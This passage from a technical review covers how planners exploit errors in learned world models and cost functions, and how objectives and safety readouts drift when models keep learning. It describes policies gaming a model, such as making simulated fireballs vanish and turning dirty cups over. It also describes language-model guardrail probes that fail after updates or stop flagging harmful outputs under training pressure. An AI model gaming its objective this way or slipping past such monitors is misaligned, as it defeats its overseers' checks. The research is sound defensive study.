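Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, come closer to isolating it. They compressed the features of the image network DINOv2 into a smaller latent state and trained one block of it to match the robot's own physical state, such as its joint positions, leaving the other dimensions free to represent the rest of the scene. This model beat DINO-WM on all three simulated tasks with a seven-jointed arm. On one of those tasks, removing the physical supervision made the arm succeed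 less often but hardly changed the quality of the reconstructed images.

Because of the compression, the new model predicted images less well than other models on Push-T and two locomotion tasks. It had the lowest latent prediction error on nearly all tasks, but each model's error is measured in its own latent space, and a latent state that discards more information is easier to predict. The planning results are therefore the better evidence. They concern the variables that are easiest to name, since a robot's sensors already measure its joints and nobody had to define "clean" or "broken".

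Programs do well when data are scarce. In *Pong*, PoE-World lost by about 12 points after a short demonstration and at most 3,000 steps of play. PPO, a standard method that trains a policy without a world model, lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, PPO scored nothing even after 20 million steps. PoE-World predicted the whole next frame correctly in only 31% of random test frames from that game, but planning depended more on getting a few facts right than on average frame accuracy. Hard constraints that ruled out physically impossible scenes barely changed the 31% figure, yet the agent fetched the key in five of nine attempts with them and only two of nine without.

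Dividing a scene into objects didn't help models handle every change either. When Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the colours in Push-T, their slot model did best, DINO-WM did nearly as well, and LeWorldModel failed badly. They attribute this mainly to the pretrained image features that the slot model and DINO-WM share. When they changed the shape of the block or the agent, all three models failed, because a new shape changes how the block and the agent push against each other.

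On these tasks, there is little evidence that naming variables generally hurts performance, and some evidence that it helps. But the researchers chose settings in which a short list of quantities or objects covers most of what matters. None of the comparisons includes a cluttered home, where the list would be long and probably incomplete, and much of the prediction might come from the unnamed residual.

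## How planning exploits errors in the model and the objective

The planner ranks plans by predicted scores, which contain errors however the designer grounds the objective. A plan can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high. Researchers call the second case model exploitation. It can happen even when the search works perfectly, because the search returns whichever plan scores highest.

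### Why search magnifies small errors

Suppose 300 plans all have a true value of 0, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of one unit. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which on average is about 2.9 units too high. With 10 plans, the average overestimate is 1.5 units, and with 9,000, the number of candidates in one search on Push-T, it is 3.8. It keeps rising with more search, but slowly, because for $n$ plans and errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ it never exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$.

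Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies that use a model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. It finds that these studies can report benefits that don't exist even when the model is accurate and well calibrated, and even when a second model, trained on held-out data, estimates the benefit.

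In the example with equal plans, the chosen plan does worse than predicted, but the planner loses nothing because any other choice would have been as good. Errors cause real harm when they are much larger for some plans than for others. Suppose the model gives one plan in a hundred a score of 5 when its true score is −5. The model scores all the other plans correctly, and their scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

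| Plans compared | Winner's predicted score (average) | Winner's true score (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 4.9 | −4.6 |

Choosing the best-scoring of ten plans works better than taking one at random. But a set of 300 contains at least one of the bad plans 95% of the time, and the planner then chooses a bad plan because it has the highest predicted score. Comparing 300 plans therefore gives far worse results than comparing ten, even though the chosen plan's predicted score keeps improving as more plans are compared.

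The cross-entropy method averages its 30 best plans instead of taking the single best, but later rounds can still concentrate on plans that benefit from a model error. Averaging would help if errors were independent from one evaluation to the next. However, a learned model makes the same mistake each time it evaluates the same plan, and similar plans often share the mistake.

### Where the error can sit

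Let $C^*$ be the cost that people would assign to the real outcome of a plan, $z$ the latent state that the encoder computes from a picture of that outcome, and $\hat z$ the state that the predictor computed in advance. The amount by which the planner underestimates the cost is

$$C^* - c(\hat z) = \big[C^* - c(z)\big] + \big[c(z) - c(\hat z)\big]$$

The first bracket is the error in the readout or cost function, which remains even if every prediction is right. The exact-simulator test in TwoRoom revealed an error of this kind.

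The second bracket can have two causes. The predictor may compute a state that represents the wrong situation, such as a dot on the far side of a wall. Or it may represent the right situation with a vector unlike those the encoder produces. A cost fitted to encoded pictures may then be inaccurate for that vector, as Singh's step-counting network was.

Errors in the model and errors in the objective can be hard to tell apart. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the kind of world model that the Dreamer agents use, on four simulated control tasks. The model's reward readout was accurate as long as new observations kept correcting the latent state. When the model ran for up to 50 steps without observations, the rewards were systematically too high. Berger and colleagues found that the imagined states drifted towards familiar regions of latent space, which seemed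 to be regions where a trained agent does well. The readout then gave a reasonable reward for a situation that the actions would not have produced, although the error might look like a readout failing on unfamiliar latent states.

### The agent that put out the fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The model learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. An evolutionary search then adjusted the policy's 1,088 weights to make the player survive longer in the model.

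In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing in some games. If a fireball began to form, the policy could move in a way that made the fireball vanish. The policy also received the model's hidden state as input, so it could respond to internal variables that no player of the real game would see.

Ha and Schmidhuber made this harder by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model draws the next state:

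| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the policy did. The policy scored almost perfectly in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the policy did better in the game than in training. Higher temperatures added more randomness and made the model too hard for the policy to learn much from it.

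In the 2018 Doom experiment, survival was the right objective, and the error was in the predictor. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that in such cases "the agent optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) called the general problem planner overfitting and proposed restricting the plans that a planner considers.

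### Accurate models that plan badly

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed why training a model to predict better may not remove the errors that matter. The model is trained to maximize the likelihood it gives to recorded next states, averaged over all the recordings, but control may depend on predicting a few moments correctly. They call this difference objective mismatch.

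In one study, researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running cheetah. Planning tended to earn more reward with models that assigned higher likelihood to expert recordings, but the researchers found no clear trend between reward and likelihood on data covering the whole range of states and actions.

Then they deliberately damaged a cart model. An evolutionary search changed only the model's last layer, about 1% of its weights, to lower the reward that a planner earned with it, with a large penalty if the likelihood got worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. An engineer comparing the two models' validation scores would have chosen the damaged one.

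As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance, and models trained too close to that path were less robust. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many fixes that followed. Lambert's group had already discussed some approaches that train the model on the task reward itself. This aligns the model's training with the agent's task, but it loses part of the advantage of a separate objective, because a model trained for one reward may lack information needed for the next, as MuZero's does.

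### Adversarial plans in recent latent models

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared the predicted and true distances to the goal when planning with the world model DINO-WM in a maze task called PointMaze. With gradient-based planning, the predicted distance fell but the true distance didn't. The cross-entropy method produced almost no gap between the two. The researchers suggest that gradient steps lead more easily to latent states outside the training data, and that the predicted cost has many poor local minima.

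On other tasks, random sampling was not as safe as it had appeared. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the planner's current plan after every round of a search, always from the same starting state. On the Wall task with DINO-WM, the cross-entropy method's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after the usual 30 rounds and to 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

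They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. Of the problems that each planner solved in at least one round, they measured the share that its final plan failed. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, that share was between 14% and 68%. In the other six it was at most 8%, and for the cross-entropy method on PointMaze with DINO-WM it was zero. The two studies therefore agree where they overlap, and the robustness that Agrawal and colleagues saw was partly due to their maze.

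Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. On Wall, at round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did. As the search narrows, the remaining candidates differ less in quality, so model error mostly determines which one the planner chooses.

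On Wall, the cause was a flaw in the published training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves one. The model learned both rates, and its validation error was normal, but the search found oversized actions that exploited the contradiction. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82%.

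Ordinary benchmarks can hide these problems. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after ten rounds and lets the agent replan. Under this procedure, the cross-entropy method succeeds in 88% of cases by its second plan.

Planners that use gradients don't always exploit errors more than those that rely on sampling. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners by how far their predicted returns exceed the returns they receive. All overestimated their returns by about 2 units with the shortest plans and about 2.5 with the longest, and a hybrid of gradients and sampling did no worse than sampling alone. But much of the overestimation arose because the training method for the value estimate favours high outcomes, so the result is weak evidence about exploitation in particular.

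### Staying close to the data

The simplest defence is to forbid anything unlike the training data, which assumes that the model is right wherever it has data. Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range of the training data. This raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 52% but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions had been outside the range. The bad plans there combined ordinary actions in a way that the model mispredicts.

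Restricting the predicted states does no better. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as real pictures are. The researchers tried several measures of unfamiliarity, but none reliably separated adversarial plans from good ones. This makes sense because the planner selects plans whose predictions resemble the goal, which is itself an ordinary picture.

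### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Another sign of error is disagreement among an ensemble of networks trained on the same data. The latent safety filter for the Jenga robot used this method, which assumes that networks that are wrong will make different errors.

Disagreement among predictors often tracks error well enough to help. On the Wall task, penalising disagreement among five predictors raised success to 61%. But Berger and colleagues found that disagreement tracked error only over single steps. When they started their models from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions' drift towards familiar regions, where the networks agree, explains both the fall in disagreement and the growing error.

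MOPO and MOReL turn uncertainty into a guarantee. Both train a policy inside a model learned from fixed recordings, and a planner could use the same penalties. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ must be at least as large as the model's true error for action $a$ in state $s$. If it is, and $\lambda$ is large enough, the total reward in the real world is at least the penalised total in the model, so exploiting an error no longer pays. The weight that the proof requires is severe. If the reward can't exceed $r_{\max}$ and each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, it is

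$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 99 times the maximum reward, so an error of 0.01 in the model's predicted probabilities cancels almost all of the maximum reward for one step. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate $u$ from the variance that the learned model predicts, and this estimate may be smaller than the true error.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary instead. A detector marks each state-action pair as known or unknown, and any unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent receives a large negative reward forever. A pair counts as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be small, so the detector may reject steps that the model predicts well. MOPO's softer penalty allows a few risky steps on the way to familiar states. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes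 Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains policies for real robots with a MOPO-style penalty.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both methods assume the reward function is known. Their pessimism therefore applies only to predictions of what will happen, not to the reward assigned to those outcomes.

### Training on the planner's mistakes

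If a planner finds errors, one can collect its plans, see what they really do and train the model on the results. Agrawal and colleagues did this with gradient-based plans, using a simulator to supply the true outcomes. They also tried adversarial training, the kind of training on disturbed data that Terver and colleagues had pointed to. For each recorded step, it looks for the small changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ to the latent state and the action that most increase the prediction error, then trains the model to reduce that error:

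$$\min_{\text{pred}} \; \operatorname*{mean}_{(z_t,\, a_t,\, z_{t+1})} \; \max_{\delta_z,\, \delta_a} \big\lVert \mathrm{pred}(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \big\rVert_2^2$$

All of the success rates below allow replanning.

| Training of the model | Planner | Push-T | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gradient | 76% | 80% | 68% |
| Plus the planner's own plans | Gradient | 76% | 80% | 88% |
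| Plus adversarial changes | Gradient | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Original | Cross-entropy | 92% | 82% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own plans helped on only one task. Adversarial training required no simulator and let the gradient planner match or beat the cross-entropy method in about a tenth of the time. It smoothed the predicted cost, which removed many of the local minima where a search could get stuck.

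Adversarial training changes the action but keeps the target $z_{t+1}$ the same, so the model learns that small changes to the action hardly matter. This assumption is reasonable for a dot in a maze, but less so for a gripper, where an error of two millimetres can mean missing a cup.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic about data. They trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and argue that its errors come from gaps in the training data's coverage. For example, when the model was given a maze layout that was not in its training data, its encoder and decoder could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a layout from training. They adapted the model to new environments with as few as 50 recordings by collecting data where its own warning signals were strongest.

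The disagreement with Agrawal and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Hansen and Wang tested their warning signals on recorded sequences that had not been selected for high predicted scores. Filling gaps in the data can lower the average error and still leave a rough cost function that a search can exploit. More data also wouldn't have fixed the problem in Wall if the new data had the same faulty positions.

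### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues propose a defence that needs no retraining of the world model. A small extra network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the actions that would lead from one to the other. If these differ from the planned actions, the plan receives a penalty. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five lead to the same state, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions.

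This raised the success rate of the final plan from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, and added at most 3.1% to planning time. The check brought no significant gain where the planner had few adversarial plans to begin with. On Push-T with another model, success was 52% with the check and 67% without it. The check works best when the actions in a block add up, as movements in a plane do, unlike the torques of a jointed arm.

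### Measuring the error while the robot works

All these defences estimate the model's error without checking its predictions against the world. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal instead use the errors that a robot can observe. Their method extends the latent safety filters described earlier and uses the same safety value $V$.

1. After each action, the encoder computes the latent state $z_t$ from the new observation, and the software records its distance from the prediction, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$.
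2. From the recorded errors it sets a radius $q$, chosen so that a target share of errors, such as 80%, should fall inside it.
3. It searches all latent states within $q$ of the next prediction for the one with the lowest $V$.
4. If even that value is above the threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

The radius adapts by an online form of conformal calibration, the method that set the maze filters' thresholds. Let $\alpha$ be the share of errors allowed outside the radius and $\alpha_t$ the current setting, which makes $q$ the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the recorded errors. After each step,

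$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \mathrm{miss}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last error fell outside and 0 if it didn't. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the values in their simulated arm task, one miss moves the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile, and each hit moves it back by one. A fixed upper limit, set from earlier recordings, stops it from growing without end.

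In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery region where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Ensemble disagreement stayed low across the region, so a filter that relied on it let the car hit an obstacle. The observed prediction error rose at once, and a new filter that used this error steered the car away. In another test, a real robot arm carried a tomato in a dustpan, and the new filter received delayed camera images. It prevented a substantial number of spills, twice as many as the best alternative.

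Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often errors fall outside the radius, but it is loose for short tasks. With the simulated arm's settings, it allows such errors on up to 47% of steps in a 100-step task, and this limit falls towards 30% as the task gets longer. The bound holds only with 95% probability, and only if the new task resembles the calibration recordings, but a filter's own interventions can make it differ from them. The robot becomes more careful only after it makes a wrong prediction, which may be too late for the first mistake.

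The shape of the set matters too. A ball in latent space can contain points that match no possible state of the world. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) finds that sets that allow implausible transitions make a filter overly pessimistic, and instead uses the model's learned dynamics to shape its sets.

### A cost that is wrong about familiar states

Suppose a kitchen-tidying robot has a readout for "clean" that was trained on photographs taken from above. The people who labelled the photographs marked upside-down cups as clean because no stain was visible. The world model was trained on recordings with thousands of upside-down cups, so it predicts them very well. A planner that minimises the number of cups the readout classifies as dirty can meet its objective by turning dirty cups over.

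None of the defences would detect this fault. The plan stays in the middle of the training data, and the predictors in an ensemble give similar outcomes for it. The actions match the predicted movements, and each new picture matches the prediction, so the conformal radius stays small. MOPO's guarantee would also hold, because the robot would receive at least the reward that the model predicted. All these methods reduce the second bracket of the formula, $c(z) - c(\hat z)$, but the fault is in the first. Replanning doesn't help either, because a new picture of an upturned cup gets the same low cost as the predicted one.

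Several readouts trained on the same labels would probably agree as well. Calibrating the readout on held-out examples limits its average error, but a planner doesn't choose average cases. Calibration also can't recover information missing from the latent state because, as Mootz and colleagues point out, a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has made a related argument about adversarial inputs to a fixed cost function.

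Finding such an error requires judging the outcome without relying on the cost function. Tian and colleagues could count failed plans because they could check in their simulators whether the goal was reached. In the kitchen, someone has to look inside the cups after the robot has finished with them.

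## What happens to the objective when the world model keeps learning

A robot that works in a home for years will encounter objects and situations that weren't in its training data, so its developers will want its world model to keep learning. The objective is meant to stay as people wrote it, and LeCun's architecture even requires part of the cost to be immutable. But if the encoder keeps training, an unchanged formula over its latent numbers can start to reward something different. The planners in the previous sections mostly avoid this problem because their designers finished training the encoder before anyone used the objective.

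### Drift, refinement and replacement

An ontology shift is a change in the variables that a model uses. Pärnpuu argues that the term covers many problems of varying difficulty, and that a large group of these are changes in the level of detail.

In the mildest case, which we can call drift, the model still represents the same concept but with different numbers, so an engineer only has to find out which numbers now represent it. The quarter turn that made a planner dim a lamp instead of moving a cup was an example of drift.

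Refinement splits one variable into several. Suppose a kitchen robot's model has a single variable for whether a cup is dirty, and further training teaches it that stains and detergent residue can occur separately. A cup with neither is clean and a cup with both is dirty, but the old objective doesn't settle whether a cup with only one is dirty, so people have to decide, as with carbon-14 and the diamond maximiser. Arbital's article on ontology identification gives a more serious example. Someone who values persons, and then learns that minds consist of parts, has to decide how much to care about a chimpanzee, which has only some of those parts. A rule that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would settle that question, possibly without anyone noticing.

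When an agent replaces its world model, the new model may have nothing that corresponds to a concept in the objective. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may not refer to atoms.

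### How quickly readouts go stale

Most measurements of drift come from language models, where researchers call readouts probes and latent states activations. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted readouts to small language models and then continued training the models. Within 1,500 steps the readouts were close to chance, but the activations still contained the information. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the old and new versions of each model and fitted an affine map (one that can rotate, stretch and shift) between the two sets of activations. With this map, the readouts worked again in all nine cases. A map restricted to rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance.

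Readouts for larger, finished models can keep working much longer. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained readouts for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later models built from each, one trained on a stronger model's reasoning and the other trained to follow instructions. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the readouts' AUC, the chance that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. The turn was partly into directions along which the requests hardly differ, so it affected AUC less than its angle suggests.

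The most likely reason for the contrast is that Dingeto's models were still forming their representations, while fine-tuning a finished model mostly builds on existing ones. Even so, fine-tuning can do lasting damage. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a coding reward lowered a frozen readout's score from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the readout at each checkpoint recovered only about half the drop.

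A readout can also keep its ranking and still fail as a safety limit. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold so that a readout flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model without changing the threshold. They ran 18 tests across 16 updates of public models. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but in ten tests the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one test it fell by at least half, which made the limit laxer. An update that adds the same amount to every score has this kind of effect, because it preserves the order of the scores but moves some of them across the threshold.

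The effect on a planner depends on how the objective uses the readout. The earlier objective for moving a cup adds a spill score, with weight $\lambda$, to the distance from the target. Adding a constant to every spill score wouldn't change the choice of plan, because it would shift every plan's total by the same amount. But an update that halved the differences between scores would have the same effect as halving $\lambda$, so the planner would accept more spills. Either change could cause errors in a safety filter with a fixed threshold, like the one for the bag of Skittles.

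Drift is worse if training pushes against the readout. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned a language model against a readout that detected harmful outputs. When the readout was frozen, the activations for harmful outputs moved across its boundary until it flagged none, although a new readout could still have separated harmful from harmless outputs. Readouts updated during training turned by up to about 90 degrees to follow the activations. A planner's designer can avoid this pressure by training the encoder only on prediction, not on the cost.

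None of these experiments used a planner's world model, so the rates may not carry over. The mechanism should still apply, because a prediction loss doesn't keep the coordinates fixed.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's method for carrying a utility function from an old model to a new one works for models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model, whose states people understand and have given utilities, and subscript 1 marks the new model. The two models must have the same actions and sensors.

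The method constructs a probabilistic map $\varphi$ from new states to old ones, where $\varphi_{ij}$ is the probability that new state $j$ corresponds to old state $i$. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \varphi_{ij}\, U_0(i)$$

This $\varphi$ works like the translation from latent states to people's variables, but with the old model's states in place of people's variables.

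If the two models were isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names of their states, the right map would be the one that matches the names. Usually they aren't, so the method looks for maps that come as close as possible. It adds a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. One can then predict the effect of an action in the new model by a detour, which translates the state into the old model, applies the old model's prediction and translates the result back. The method chooses both maps to make such detours accurate in each direction and to make the two models predict similar observations:

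$$\min_{\varphi,\psi} \; \sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. Where the true outcome is certain, it equals $-\ln p$, with $p$ the probability that the detour gives to that outcome. (The observation terms follow de Blanc's description in words, since the matrices in the printed formula don't multiply.)

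In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values, and the best result gave this map:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old cell 2 |
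|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent moves right from new cell 4. The map turns new cell 4 into old cell 3, the old model moves the agent to old cell 4, and $\psi$ turns that into new cell 5, which is correct. The same procedure is less accurate from new cell 2. It leads to old cell 3, which $\psi$ translates as new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and as new cell 3 with probability 0.283. The correct cell is new cell 3, so this move adds $-\ln 0.283 \approx 1.26$ to the total. Some error is unavoidable because the five new cells can't match the four old ones exactly.

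For the agent's goal, the method assigns utility 1 to the new right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect. But this goal is easy to carry over because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If the goal were instead to stand in old cell 2, the middle cell would count as half a success, as the last column of the table shows, although nobody decided that it should.

Small accidental differences in the hill-climbing result can then change what the agent does, even though the corridor is symmetrical. Suppose that each step of delay halves the utility, and the agent starts at the right end. Stopping in the middle cell after two steps is worth $0.503 \times 2^{-2} \approx 0.126$, and going on to cell 2 is worth $2^{-3} = 0.125$, so the agent stops in the middle. In the mirror image of this task, the goal is old cell 3 and the agent starts at the left end. The middle cell is now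 worth only $0.496 \times 2^{-2} = 0.124$, so the agent goes on to the goal.

The method also does not account for the reason behind a goal. If someone wanted the agent at the right end because a power socket was three steps from the left end, the agent should now stand in cell 4. De Blanc mentions cell 4 as a less plausible answer, but the map gives that cell no utility.

A worse failure can occur when two old states look alike and respond alike to every action. Suppose they differ only in whether a cup belongs to Ann or Ben, and the objective protects Ann's cup. A map that swaps the two states fits as well as the correct one, because the criterion depends only on the models' structure. The new objective could then protect Ben's cup instead.

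De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. He also leaves continuous models to others, and LeWorldModel's latent states are continuous. The method assumes that people could already read the old model, so it can preserve a grounded objective but can't create one. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes de Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt and notes that much work remains on which changes to a model leave its answers the same.

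### Freezing, refitting and anchoring

The simplest protection is to freeze the encoder and train only the predictor, as DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC already do. The latent numbers keep their meaning, and a robot can still learn that a new kind of bag is stiff. But if the encoder doesn't register detergent residue, the robot will never represent it, however many sticky cups it handles. Developers could retrain the encoder only between released versions, which would give them time to check the objective. Waiting for a new release would be awkward for an agent that has to master new subjects on its own. Steven Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), considers it out of the question for a very capable agent to stop learning about the world.

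If the encoder changes, developers can refit the readouts. Because people's labels are attached to pictures rather than latent states, developers can run the stored pictures through the new encoder and retrain the readout on the existing labels. This corrects for drift, provided the new encoder keeps the information. Refinement, however, needs new labels. If every stain-free cup in the stored pictures was also free of residue, the refitted readout could respond to either property, and its accuracy on those pictures wouldn't reveal which. Someone has to notice the cups that have residue but no stains and decide how to label them.

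Dingeto's repair needed no labels at all. Applied to a planner, it would use pictures that both encoders have processed. With $z_i$ for the old latent state of picture $i$ and $z'_i$ for the new one, an engineer fits a matrix $M$ and a vector $b$ and passes new states through them before computing the old cost:

$$\min_{M,\,b} \sum_i \lVert M z'_i + b - z_i \rVert_2^2, \qquad c'(z') = c(Mz' + b)$$

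This resembles de Blanc's map, but the engineer can see from paired pictures which states correspond instead of inferring it from the models' structure. Shire and Kim report that Duan (2026) repaired all 111 stale readouts in one set of tests by realigning activations, counting a repair as successful if it regained half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70. That standard is a poor test of thresholds. When Shire and Kim realigned activations with a common form of linear regression, the share of harmless prompts flagged was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked much better, bringing the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the study's first group of tests.

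Realignment also discards what the new model has learned, because it translates everything back into the old variables. A robot with a realigned objective would treat two cups that differ only in residue as equally clean.

Developers can instead make the world model keep certain quantities readable while it learns. Dingeto trained linear readouts together with a language model, so that the model's training loss rose if it lost the chosen information. With 64 chosen words in a small pretrained model, newly fitted readouts reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without this training, and the model's predictions hardly got worse. With 512 words, most of them rare, the jointly trained readouts at first got a low loss by always predicting "absent", and the model learned nothing useful from them. Dingeto discovered this by fitting separate readouts, and fixed it by giving rare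 words more weight. For a robot, the method would need labels throughout training. Sensors can provide labels for joint angles, but people would have to label whether something is "clean".

Specifying the objective with a goal picture avoids most of the work of updating it when the model changes. The planner encodes the picture with the current encoder, so the objective depends on an example rather than on fixed coordinates in the model. However, the same picture may require a closer match in lighting after an update than before. Arbital suggests a more general method, using a program that finds a concept in the model by a description or as the cause of certain pictures, and that runs again after every update. The program would have to find the right concept each time, and its designers would need to understand the model's format well enough to write it.

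Finally, the agent can ask people. Developers could keep the old encoder and readout, score each new situation with both versions, and send the disagreements to a person, who might be asked whether a sticky but stainless cup is clean. This would miss the upside-down cups in the earlier example, because both versions would have learned the same labelling mistake. As Arbital notes, an ontology shift could also leave the agent unsure whom to ask.

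Some questions may have no answer yet. In a discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant says that a case such as a diamond taken apart and reassembled molecule by molecule can stay unresolved. The other replies that without a true boundary, a safety guarantee has nothing to guarantee. A planner could treat unresolved cases as forbidden until someone decides, which is safe as long as doing nothing is safe.

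### How genes might attach values to learned concepts

Evolution seems to have solved a version of this problem. People form their concepts during their lives, yet most come to care about their families and fear death. If genes can attach values to concepts that don't exist at birth, engineers might be able to copy the method.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't directly wire circuits to learned concepts. The concept of death, for example, probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death. Even if learning puts each concept in roughly the same relative position in most people, Turner notes that the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept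 "person" would miss it in them, yet they still care about other people. Genes can wire circuits to the senses, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place. Turner infers that most human values grow out of fairly simple innate rewards and learning, and puts the chance that genes access several interesting mental events at about 3%.

Byrnes agrees that genes can't know where a concept will form, and proposes a way around it. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* illustrates the idea with baby geese, which follow whatever they imprint on soon after hatching:

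1. A hard-wired detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything in view that looks roughly like a mother.
2. From 13 to 16 hours after hatching, each response serves as a label. A learned predictor adjusts until it gives a high output for whatever the gosling's world model is representing at that moment.
3. The predictor then stops learning for good. Its output runs to a fixed place in the brain, where innate circuits can use it to reward staying close.

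The predictor is a readout trained on labels from a crude rule applied to the senses. Byrnes offers this account as a plausible algorithm, not established neuroscience. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* uses the same arrangement to explain why someone who is afraid of spiders also reacts to being told that one is behind them. An innate detector responds to skittering shapes, and the predictor it trains learns to respond to the concept of a spider.

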